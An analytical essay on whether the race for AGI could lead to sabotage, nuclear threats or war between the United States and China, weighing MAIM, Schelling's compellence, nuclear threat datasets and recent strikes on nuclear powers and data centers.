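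A state might expect to be destroyed anyway because its rival could lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten every country's survival. China could not protect itself from this danger by conceding everything to Washington. This reason for attacking does not depend on American intentions or on whether AI can find Chinese submarines.

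Powell also describes another reason for war. A state may prefer to fight if paying for deterrence year after year costs more than trying to eliminate the threat. If AI made offensive weapons much cheaper for the United States, China might have to keep buying new submarines, decoys and communications systems just to maintain its existing deterrent. But this would justify war with a nuclear power only if the expected losses were fairly small.

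### The laggard and the leader

A lagging state that fears being disarmed would probably attack the leader's AI program, since it could not destroy the leader's nuclear forces. China is the usual example, but it could also try to catch up by copying American advances. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack AI projects because it cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest that a state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might even prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

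The leader has a different motive, to keep its monopoly on AGI. Its advantage may be greatest soon after it gets AGI and then shrink as others catch up, so it too could expect to decline. Goldstein and Salib think it might start a war of conquest before any rival has AGI. If its AGI could disable other countries' nuclear weapons, the leader could demand tribute or annex territory. The RAND researchers consider war to preserve a monopoly more likely than war to prevent one.

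Until AGI has produced weapons that can disarm the rival, however, the leader faces the same retaliation as before. Delaney also distinguishes between being able to defeat any rival and being able to do so while losing almost nothing. A United States that could defeat China might still choose not to attack if a few Chinese warheads could reach American cities, or if the war would divert resources from a booming economy.

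The two motives can reinforce each other. If China thinks the United States will attack once it can, China has more reason to believe it will be destroyed anyway. If American leaders realize this, they may expect a Chinese attack and decide to strike first. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace but cannot trust each other not to shoot first. In the example where each side would lose 10 by fighting, no peaceful bargain is stable if striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points.

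Fearon doubts that an advantage from attacking first often causes war by itself. The European powers had lived in peace with the same military technology for years before July 1914. In his chapter on AGI, he considers a planned nuclear first strike unlikely and worries more about a severe crisis in which two governments each fear that the other will strike first.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

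Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to intervene long before a rival has such weapons. They forecast that rivals will sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. Since every state knows this, none should risk trying. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation from spying to secret sabotage, then open sabotage, then physical attacks on data centers and power plants. The last step is wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary because AI projects are so vulnerable to spying and sabotage.

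They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and design their own successors. Even a tenfold acceleration would fit a decade of progress into a year. A lead of a few months could then grow into an enormous gap, the kind of large and rapid shift in power that leads to war in Powell's model. Sabotage would give the lagging state a way to prevent the shift with smaller losses than a war would bring.

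Nuclear deterrence discourages a rival from using weapons it already has, whereas MAIM is meant to stop the rival from getting superintelligence at all. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They conclude that MAIM does not require a secure second strike, and that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who did it.

### Whether the threat of sabotage would deter

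Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states will behave this way. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they argue that a dangerous gap may never open, because AI may improve gradually and China may be able to steal American models. Theft could reduce the motive for war. Fearon's theory implies that a rising state can make itself safer by giving up some of its new strength, and successful theft would take some of that strength without the state's consent.

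They also argue that MAIM has no clear red line. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a country could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems worth a confrontation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be.

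Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as one red line. Another critic, David Abecassis, objects that recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals had time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections this would take months to years. If those projections are wrong, a state that relied on this red line would act too late, so a cautious government might want to attack earlier on weaker evidence.

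Wildeford and Delaney's most serious objection is that the victim's nuclear weapons may deter the sabotage. The US government's 2018 review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data center would be more provocative. Chinese leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war. If so, the threat of sabotage would not be credible, and the United States could continue its AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney note that Washington could encourage this outcome by protecting those projects and committing in advance to massive retaliation, though they call that strategy risky.

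Soon after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND raised a different problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue that a threat of sabotage may not give a state enough reason to halt its AI program. A state that halts gives up the program it would otherwise risk losing to sabotage, while continuing at least gives it a chance of success.

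Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage has value even when it fails to stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose less dangerous ways of developing AI. If it refused all negotiation and kept fortifying its program, other states would know its intentions and could justifiably consider stronger measures.

This reply partly answers Rehman and colleagues, because a state that continues its AI program now risks more than the program itself. But stronger measures look more like an ordinary attack on a nuclear power, so the victim's second strike matters more. Secret sabotage is the least likely to cause a nuclear war, but it is also the easiest for a determined state to endure. MAIM therefore seems better suited to slowing a rival than to stopping one willing to take large risks.

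Rehman and colleagues also warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree but attribute the danger to the race itself, arguing that without cooperation, rational states will escalate whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They say inspections and agreed limits would make escalation less likely. Some of the critics' objections to MAIM therefore give no reason to expect peace. If sabotage does not work, a frightened state might go to war rather than accept its rival's lead.

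Delaney has put rough probabilities on the argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. He gives a 60 percent chance that China, if it expected this, would delay American AI by at least six months through cyberattacks, sabotage or more violent means, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would work as its proponents forecast.

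Multiplying the same figures gives a chance of about 17 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks the American program and the United States refuses to back down. This would not necessarily mean war, since the attacks might be limited to cyberspace and the United States might simply rebuild.

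## The view that a lagging state could halt a rival's program with nuclear threats

A state that fears its rival's AI program could also threaten nuclear war unless the rival stops the program. China might announce, for example, that it will use nuclear weapons if American companies do not shut down their largest training runs within a month. This would stop the program without an attack if the United States complied, but if it refused, China would have to start a nuclear war or back down in public.

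### Why compelling is harder than deterring

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished compellence from deterrence in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), and thought compellence was usually harder. A state can make a deterrent threat and then wait, because nothing happens unless the rival acts. A compellent threat needs a deadline, since otherwise the rival can stall forever. Giving in to a compellent threat is also more humiliating, because the government has to reverse course in public, whereas a government that heeds a deterrent threat can say it never meant to act. A government that gives in to a compellent threat also needs some assurance that the demands will end there. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, note that studies of past threats support Schelling's view.

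If China told the United States never to begin a certain kind of AI training, that would be deterrence, but telling it to halt training already under way would be compellence. China would therefore do better to make its threat early, before American companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the training. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is based on similar reasoning, but its main threat is sabotage.

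### Why the threat might work

The lagging state may care more about the outcome. Chinese leaders who expected American AGI to end their rule would be defending their survival, while the United States would be giving up an advantage. Delaney observes that the American public does not greatly desire world dominance but would badly want to avoid a nuclear war. The United States could also achieve most of its aims if both countries remained great powers.

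As in Fearon's auction, China could make up for its smaller arsenal by caring more than its rival about the outcome, but only while enough of its nuclear forces would survive a first strike to retaliate. If Chinese leaders expect AI to expose their submarines and mobile launchers in five years, they would see their threat as strongest now.

The lagging state could also threaten to raise the risk of nuclear war instead of threatening a suicidal attack. Schelling described threats that "leave something to chance", in which a state takes steps that could lead to war without anyone choosing it. It might put its nuclear forces on alert or move missiles forward, which would make an accident or a misread warning more likely. The rival may take that risk seriously even if it would never believe a threat to attack deliberately.

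If each step carries a 1 percent chance of nuclear war, five steps carry a total risk of 4.9 percent and ten carry 9.6 percent. Under the starting values of the break-even test above, China should accept a risk of at most 10 percent if a halt would remove the danger entirely. If the United States values continuing its program at 4 percent of what it would lose in a nuclear war, its limit is 4 percent, and it should give way before the fifth step.

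These figures are illustrative, and the result changes if the United States thinks that halting would let China take the lead. It would then face the same danger as China, its limit would also be 10 percent, and neither side would have an advantage. Governments may also exceed their limits. After surviving four steps, a leader may treat that risk as past and consider only the 1 percent risk of the next step.

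### Why the rival might refuse

If the United States ignored every step, China would have to decide whether to launch a nuclear attack, which would replace a possible future defeat with almost certain destruction. American officials might well conclude that China was bluffing, particularly since Delaney notes that it has issued many "final warnings" that led to little. A nuclear threat would also contradict China's declared policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Downes and Glaser suggest that this could make the threat either less credible or more so, because a government that breaks such a norm may be showing how much it cares.

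Leaders may also be unwilling to leave anything to chance. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) argue that governments dislike giving up control and so rarely take the steps that would make a nuclear threat believable.

Even a frightened American government might not know how to comply. A demand to "stop" could mean ending the largest training runs, all research on better algorithms or the construction of new data centers. The lack of a clear red line, already a problem for threats of sabotage, is worse when the threat is nuclear war. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that verification would be difficult because civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's commercial and military secrets. In 1962, by contrast, American aircraft could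 photograph Soviet missiles leaving Cuba.

Yielding might also invite more demands. If a nuclear threat stopped American training runs, Beijing could try another over chip exports or Taiwan. China could also continue its own program while the American one stood still, and once it had AGI, it could more easily break any promise it had made. The commitment problem would therefore apply to China's promises as well as American ones. Delaney thinks that a China frightened enough to take such risks would probably also agree to limit its own AI.

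### What the statistics show

Political scientists have tried to measure whether nuclear weapons help states compel others. *Militarized Compellent Threats* (Sechser 2011) introduced a dataset of 210 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change the status quo and threatened force if it refused. The dataset contains 242 challenger-target pairs and excludes demands between states already at war. Sechser and Fuhrmann used it to compare challengers with and without nuclear weapons. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

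Threats by nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for other challengers. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16 percent, compared with 33 percent in all other cases. After adjusting for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann estimated a success rate of 29 percent with nuclear weapons and 41 percent without. That difference was too uncertain to show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, but the study found no sign that they help.

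The dataset gives little support for the idea that nuclear powers did badly because they made demands that were harder to win. Territory or leadership was at issue in 51 percent of their demands, compared with 72 percent for other states. They also took only slightly more risk, mobilizing or displaying military force in 78 percent of cases, compared with 74 percent for other challengers.

Matthew Kroenig reached a different conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He examined 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in 20 crises and found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to prevail. The two studies appeared in the same journal issue, and the two sides have argued ever since over what counts as success.

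Kroenig used the International Crisis Behavior dataset, which records who won each crisis, regardless of how. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 percent of its observations contain no coercive threat. The dataset lists the 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, though neither country demanded anything of the other. It also lists the 1991 Gulf War as an American victory, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann count the ultimatum to Iraq as a failure because the United States had to fight.

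Kroenig replied on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that the crisis data had proved reliable over time and that the finding held up under many different checks. He called the rival study careless social science. Another critic, Kyle Beardsley, asked in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* whether some of Sechser and Fuhrmann's findings depend on which state they label the challenger. In the Cuban missile crisis, for instance, the United States made the demand, but the Soviet Union had started the crisis by sending the missiles.

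Sechser and Fuhrmann's study and Kroenig's mostly concern the effects of having nuclear weapons rather than of threatening to use them. Downes and Glaser found that a nuclear threat backed the demand in only 12 percent of Sechser and Fuhrmann's cases with nuclear-armed challengers, and in 17 percent of Kroenig's cases. Neither study is encouraging for a lagging state. If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, China's nuclear weapons would not help it coerce the United States, and if Kroenig is right, the larger American arsenal would favor Washington.

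### Ten nuclear threats

Downes and Glaser looked for cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and threatened to use nuclear weapons. They found ten such threats and judged that three had succeeded.

| Year | Who threatened whom | Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States, Japan | Surrender | Success |
| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal area | Failure; they left under American economic pressure |
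| 1958 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Failure |
| 1961 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Failure |
| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Success, with American concessions |
| June 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Failure |
| August 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Success |
| October 1969 | United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Failure; Moscow could not tell what the alert was for |
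| 1973 | United States, Egypt | Withdraw a request for foreign troops | Failure; the threat was very vague |
| 2001–02 | India, Pakistan | End support for terrorist groups | Failure after superficial concessions |

Ten cases are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. Even if they were independent, three successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. In all three successes, the state making the threat also had the stronger nuclear force. The Berlin crises are a closer match for a Chinese threat over AI, because the Soviet Union had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and was demanding that the Americans give up something they already held. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, let his deadlines pass, and the Western powers stayed in West Berlin.

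Downes and Glaser's later article, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, explains why the outcomes of these threats are so hard to predict. States that expect a nuclear threat and are unwilling to face it usually back out early, so the ones that remain tend to be evenly matched. The outcome then depends on what each side does to show its resolve. A surprise threat is different because the target has not yet taken the nuclear balance into account. If Washington had never thought of its data centers as a nuclear issue, a Chinese threat might be a shock. But China has no nuclear advantage to exploit, so the threat would mainly show how much China cared about the issue.

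### The Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969

In 1969, Soviet officials hinted that they might destroy China's nuclear weapons program while it was still small. The crisis began on March 2, when Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a tiny uninhabited island that both countries claimed, and killed 30 to 50 soldiers. According to *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010), Mao Zedong wanted to discourage Soviet aggression, but Moscow saw the ambush as Chinese aggression. On March 15 the two armies fought a larger battle, with about 2,000 Chinese troops and at least 50 Soviet tanks and armored carriers.

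Moscow then offered border talks while making nuclear threats. Soviet radio stations told Chinese listeners in Mandarin about the power and range of Soviet nuclear missiles, though Moscow denied threatening anyone. China's premier, Zhou Enlai, thought this was an empty show of strength. In May, China said it would negotiate only if Moscow first admitted that the existing border treaties were unequal, which Moscow had already refused to do. In June, Soviet bombers practiced attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites, and China still did not give way.

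On August 13, Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in another ambush. Five days later Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Soviet officials also sounded out foreign communist parties. Documents collected by Burr (2001) show that the State Department dismissed Davydov's question as a curiosity and put the chance of an attack at less than even. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, disagreed, writing that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly".

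On August 27, CIA director Richard Helms told reporters about the Soviet inquiries. Chinese leaders began planning to evacuate the cities that day, and the next day they ordered a mobilization along the border. Zhou met the Soviet premier at Beijing airport on September 11, and on October 7 China dropped its earlier condition and agreed to talks. By then Mao feared that the talks were a cover for a surprise attack. China's leaders left Beijing in mid-October, and on October 18 the country put its nuclear forces on full alert. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) describes this as the only time China has done so. Talks opened two days later, but the two countries did not settle the dispute for more than a decade.

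Scholars disagree about whether the August threat succeeded. Sechser and Fuhrmann count it as a failure under their main definition because there was fighting before China complied. Under a looser definition, they count it as a success, but a "feeble" one because China made no concessions in the talks. Downes and Glaser call it a success because Moscow had demanded only that China negotiate. Hyun-Binn Cho argues that a friendly message from President Nixon gave China another reason to agree, by encouraging its leaders to think that talks with Moscow would bring them closer to Washington. Downes and Glaser reply that there is no direct evidence of this from Mao or his inner circle.

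Gerson found no evidence that Moscow had seriously considered a nuclear attack, so the threat may have worked as a bluff. But Moscow was threatening a country with fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, and it wanted only a meeting. China would be asking the United States, which has hundreds of warheads at sea, to give up what might be the most valuable technology in the world. The crisis also shows that a threat can be dangerous when it succeeds. Soviet officials wanted to frighten China into negotiating, but the fear also led China to put a small, vulnerable nuclear force on alert.

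### Russian threats over Ukraine

Russia's threats over Ukraine are closer to the AI case in one way, because Russia and the United States both have secure second strikes. When Russia invaded in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen, and within days he raised the alert level of Russia's nuclear forces. In September, with his army in retreat, Putin promised to defend Russian territory by all available means and said this was not a bluff. Russia soon claimed to have annexed four Ukrainian regions. It announced in 2023 that it was moving nuclear weapons to Belarus, and in 2024 it broadened the conditions under which it said it might use nuclear weapons.

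These threats seem to have worked better as deterrence than as compellence. The United States and its allies did not send troops to fight, and they hesitated for months before supplying tanks, fighter aircraft and longer-range missiles. Fear of nuclear escalation was one reason, though they might have stayed out of the war anyway. But they kept arming Ukraine, and Ukraine did not give up the annexed regions. Ukraine's army retook the city of Kherson six weeks after Russia had declared it Russian, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response to later Ukrainian attacks on its territory.

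In January 2024, Downes and Glaser still described a Russian nuclear threat to force a settlement as a future possibility. They thought it could win limited concessions, depending on whether Russia visibly prepared to use a weapon. A Chinese threat over AI might likewise make Washington more cautious about certain military uses of AI without persuading it to stop developing the technology.

### RAND's model of the race

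RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also models the AGI race as a game between the United States and China. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would make the largest economic gains by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the rivalry even less stable.

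RAND's summary of the model does not mention nuclear coercion, so it is not evidence that such threats would succeed or fail. But the model starts with a situation in which each country gains by sabotaging the other even when the other cooperates, which suggests that a halt would be hard to arrange. Washington would have no reason to trust China's promise to leave it alone after the United States halted its program. Root also finds that cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that AGI poses to both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. A leading state that shares its rival's fear of AGI has less to lose by halting.

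### Which AI programs are easiest to threaten

A nuclear threat is more believable if the AI program endangers the lagging state's survival. Sechser and Fuhrmann think most such threats fail partly because the state making them is rarely in mortal danger, and they allow that extremely high stakes could change the outcome. China could more plausibly make a nuclear threat over an American AI project to track its submarines than over a better coding assistant. But it would also have to convince Washington that it took the danger seriously. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and such doubts would make a threat look like a bluff.

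The success of a nuclear threat, like that of sabotage, also depends on how fast AI improves. A threat is most likely to work if AI improves over a year or two, because China could then raise the pressure gradually and leave time for negotiation.

Large, concentrated data centers make a halt easier to specify and verify, but they are also easier to sabotage, which could make a nuclear threat less believable. Downes and Glaser argue that targets doubt nuclear threats from a state that could get what it wants by less drastic means, and China could try a cyberattack first. Moving the work underground or spreading it across many small sites would make sabotage harder, but also make a halt harder to verify. If the same computers run banks and hospitals, shutting them down would harm the United States far more than abandoning a separate military project.

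China would have a better chance if it asked for limits on both countries' programs, with inspections, than if it demanded that the United States stop alone. Washington would then have less reason to fear falling behind. It might also be able to comply without appearing to surrender because, as Delaney suggests, it could attribute the slowdown to its own safety concerns.

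## Would bombing data centers lead to nuclear war?

The claim that attacking a nuclear power's AI program is suicidal assumes that bombing data centers would lead to nuclear war. Normally, the victim would first have to strike back, the exchange would have to grow into a wider war, and one side would then have to use a nuclear weapon. Suppose the United States bombs a few Chinese data centers and China is 90 percent likely to strike back. If retaliation has a 20 percent chance of leading to a wider war, and that war has a 5 percent chance of going nuclear, the overall risk of nuclear war is 0.9 percent. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a strike could be very likely to provoke retaliation and still be unlikely to cause a nuclear war.

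Multiplying the probabilities of the steps may also understate the danger, because a war can skip steps. If Chinese commanders mistook the raid for an attack on their missiles, they might want to launch them before any conventional war had begun.

### From an air strike to a wider war

If the United States bombed the Chinese mainland, China's government would very likely retaliate, because doing nothing would make it look weak at home. But the retaliation could be small. After American bombers hit Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran gave warning before firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed within about a day. China might likewise strike one base and then declare its retaliation over.

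China would find it hard to bomb American data centers in return, because its bombers lack the range and its missiles that can reach the continental United States are thought to carry nuclear warheads. If China put conventional warheads on some of those missiles, American radar operators could not tell them from nuclear ones in flight. A cyberattack on American data centers or a missile attack on American bases in Asia would be less likely to cause a nuclear alarm. But an attack on bases in Japan could bring Japan into the war.

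The risk of nuclear war also depends on the size of the American raid. To reach data centers deep inside China, American forces might first attack radars and air defenses, and China's leaders would then see a much broader assault than a strike on a few buildings.

The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror* (1965) that if two states are confident neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to start a smaller one. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. It implies that secure second strikes could make the bombing of data centers more likely, even as they make a nuclear attack less likely. However, the paradox depends on leaders believing they can keep a war small, and a president who thinks any fight with China could escalate has good reason not to start one.

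### Declared nuclear policies

China's government has made the strictest promise of the three. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the State Council Information Office repeated that China will not use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". Taken literally, this rules out a nuclear reply to conventional bombing, even if the bombing destroyed every data center in the country.

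Other governments cannot verify China's no-first-use pledge, and American officials doubt that it would hold in every case. According to The Nation Thailand's *China's expanding nuclear arsenal*, the Pentagon thinks China might use nuclear weapons first if conventional attacks endangered its nuclear forces or their command, or had effects close to those of a nuclear strike. The Pentagon's latest annual report on China is shorter than earlier ones, but Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, explains that it concentrates on new information, so an omission is weak evidence that the Pentagon has changed its mind.

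Some Chinese officials have also privately insisted that a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces would count as a nuclear attack, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *China Defense White Paper Describes Nuclear Escalation*. The pledge would then not rule out a nuclear response. None of these exceptions clearly covers a commercial data center, though one that also handled military communications would be harder to classify.

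A false alarm could also lead China to unintentionally break its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The State Council Information Office says China is improving its early warning and rapid response. If China adopted launch on warning and its officers mistook a conventional raid for a nuclear one, they could launch nuclear weapons believing they were retaliating.

The more firmly American leaders believe the pledge, the safer an attack on Chinese data centers will look to them, so China is better protected if they have some doubts.

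American policy leaves more room for a nuclear response. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) limits nuclear use to "extreme circumstances" in which the United States must defend its own vital interests or those of its allies. These circumstances may include a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects. The department rejected a no-first-use pledge because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage. It did not say whether destroying the country's leading AI projects would count as such an attack.

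The Trump administration chose to conduct a less formal "nuclear strategy review" in 2026, according to *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favors arms control. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon official leading the review, confirmed in August that declared policy would not change. The association reported his remarks in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). Washington has traditionally refused to acknowledge mutual vulnerability with China, but Colby came close to doing so when he said that "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate".

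Colby wants more options for limited nuclear use. Without them, he argued, a president might refuse to order a large nuclear strike whose consequences were out of proportion to the dispute. His argument applies well to data centers, since few people would expect a president to risk American cities to retaliate for an attack on them. A threat to use one small weapon would be easier to believe. The Arms Control Association objects that adding such options would make nuclear war more likely.

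Russia has published the broadest conditions for using nuclear weapons. Its current doctrine, adopted in November 2024, allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus (Russian Federation, 2024). The 2020 version required a threat to "the very existence of the state" (Arms Control Association, *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*). Russia also reserves the right to use nuclear weapons after a strike on sites its nuclear forces need to respond, or if it has reliable information that large numbers of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones have taken off and are crossing its border. That last condition could cover a large raid on data centers, because it applies regardless of the intended target.

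These conditions permit a nuclear response without requiring one, and Russia deliberately keeps its rivals guessing about when it would act. The Polish Institute of International Affairs concluded in *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* that the lower threshold did not make nuclear use in Ukraine more likely. How governments have responded to attacks is better evidence than their stated policies, because governments have reasons to sound more dangerous than they are or, in China's case, less dangerous.

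### How a conventional strike could look like a nuclear one

A country under conventional attack might use nuclear weapons because it fears losing them. Caitlin Talmadge, a political scientist, examined this danger in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), using the case of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. American forces would want to sink Chinese submarines and destroy conventional missiles, radars and communications. Some of these targets also serve China's nuclear forces or are hard to distinguish from nuclear ones. An American crew hunting attack submarines, for example, might sink a submarine carrying nuclear missiles.

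Talmadge concluded that such a campaign would threaten much, but not all, of China's nuclear arsenal. She put more weight on what Chinese leaders would infer about American intentions. If they thought a disarming first strike was coming next, they might see limited nuclear use as their least bad option.

Many early-warning and communications satellites support both conventional and nuclear operations. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), a study of command systems, James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, described three ways a non-nuclear attack on these satellites could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. The country attacked might mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike. It might fear that its own nuclear forces would not survive much longer. Or it might decide to act before it lost the sensors it needs to destroy or intercept the enemy's missiles.

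Bombing a commercial data center need not threaten China's nuclear forces, since the building may have no connection to them. But the raid could still resemble an attack on those forces. China has encouraged companies to build data centers in inland regions including Gansu and Inner Mongolia, both of which also have new missile silos. The American B-2 bomber, which might fly such a mission, can carry nuclear weapons. Chinese officers watching bombers head inland might not know their target, and might not believe an American assurance that it was a data center.

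Data centers are also becoming less separate from military command. Kahn (2026) writes in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that American military networks run on the same commercial cloud services as banks and ride-hailing apps. If China's forces come to depend on commercial computing in the same way, bombing a data center might cut off the information that Chinese leaders use to judge whether their missiles are safe. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* warns that attacks on a rival's military algorithms could blind the rival and trigger a "dead hand", a system for automatic nuclear retaliation.

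Talmadge describes a major war with weeks of attacks on many kinds of military targets. A single raid on three or four buildings would give Chinese leaders much less reason to fear for their nuclear arsenal. The danger of nuclear war grows if the attacker has to hit more sites, suppress more radars and attack again the next night.

### Attacks on nuclear powers' own territory

Nuclear-armed states have suffered conventional attacks at home several times without using nuclear weapons. In early 1999, less than a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers secretly occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India lost about 500 soldiers driving them out. Scholars often cite Kargil as an example of the stability-instability paradox, because Pakistani planners seem to have expected nuclear weapons to keep India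 from widening the war.

India's government limited the conflict by ordering its air force not to cross the dividing line, even though this made the fighting harder. President Bill Clinton pressed Pakistan to withdraw, and Pakistan could do so without admitting defeat because it had claimed that the intruders were local militants. The territory was also remote and already in dispute, so losing it would not have endangered the Indian state.

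In August 2024, Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region and within weeks held roughly 1,000 square kilometers. No foreign army had occupied Russian territory since the Second World War. Russia fought back with conventional forces, later with help from North Korean soldiers, and had retaken nearly all of that land by the following spring. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and no prospect of marching on Moscow, and Russia was advancing elsewhere in the war. Russia could have lost China's support and drawn in the United States by using a nuclear weapon to recover land that its army could retake without one.

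Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in June 2025 is more relevant to Acton's concerns. Ukrainian agents smuggled drones into Russia and used them against air bases thousands of kilometers apart. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10, including some of a type that carries nuclear cruise missiles. Russia could have argued that the attack met its doctrine's conditions for using nuclear weapons, but it responded with conventional missiles and drones.

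The attack left Russia's silos, mobile launchers and submarines intact, so it barely affected Russia's ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike. It also had an obvious conventional purpose, because Russia had been using the bombers to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities. Moscow had little reason to suspect that a nuclear attack would follow, especially since Ukraine has no nuclear weapons.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the closest precedent for a strike on data centers, because both countries had nuclear weapons and each hit the other's territory. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India fired missiles at what it called terrorist camps, some of them in Pakistan's most populous province. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, and both sides then used drones and missiles. On May 10 India struck several Pakistani air bases, including one near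 the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan attacked Indian bases, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire that day.

India had tried to limit the conflict by saying its first strikes were against militants, not Pakistan's armed forces. Neither country sent an army across the border, and both could tell their people they had won. The United States and other governments also urged them to stop. Still, within four days the two countries were striking much more sensitive targets, and fear of what might come next probably helped end the fighting. Nuclear weapons seem to have limited this conflict but didn't prevent it.

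Four cases cannot show that the risk is negligible. If each attack had carried a 5 percent chance of nuclear war, there would still have been about an 81 percent chance that none of the four led to one. Even if the risk had been 40 percent per attack, the chance of avoiding nuclear war all four times would have been about 13 percent. The record makes it hard to believe that nuclear retaliation is practically certain, but it cannot show whether the risk is low enough to be worth taking.

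An American attack on Chinese data centers would also differ from all four cases. Ukraine could not conquer Russia, and India was not trying to keep Pakistan permanently weaker. Chinese leaders might see an attack on their AI program as the first step toward domination by a country capable of it. They would then have more reason to take nuclear risks than Russia had over Kursk. But the attack might kill few people and take no territory, so a nuclear reply would look wildly disproportionate.

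### Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers

Governments already treat data centers as military targets. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026) describes Iran's wider barrage against Gulf states as retaliation for American and Israeli strikes that killed its supreme leader. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* calls this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider.

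Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site because such centers supported enemy military and intelligence work. The American military uses Amazon's cloud, including to run Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence tasks, but Kahn notes that it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected that work. Sam Winter-Levy expects more such attacks, in the Middle East and elsewhere, as AI becomes more important.

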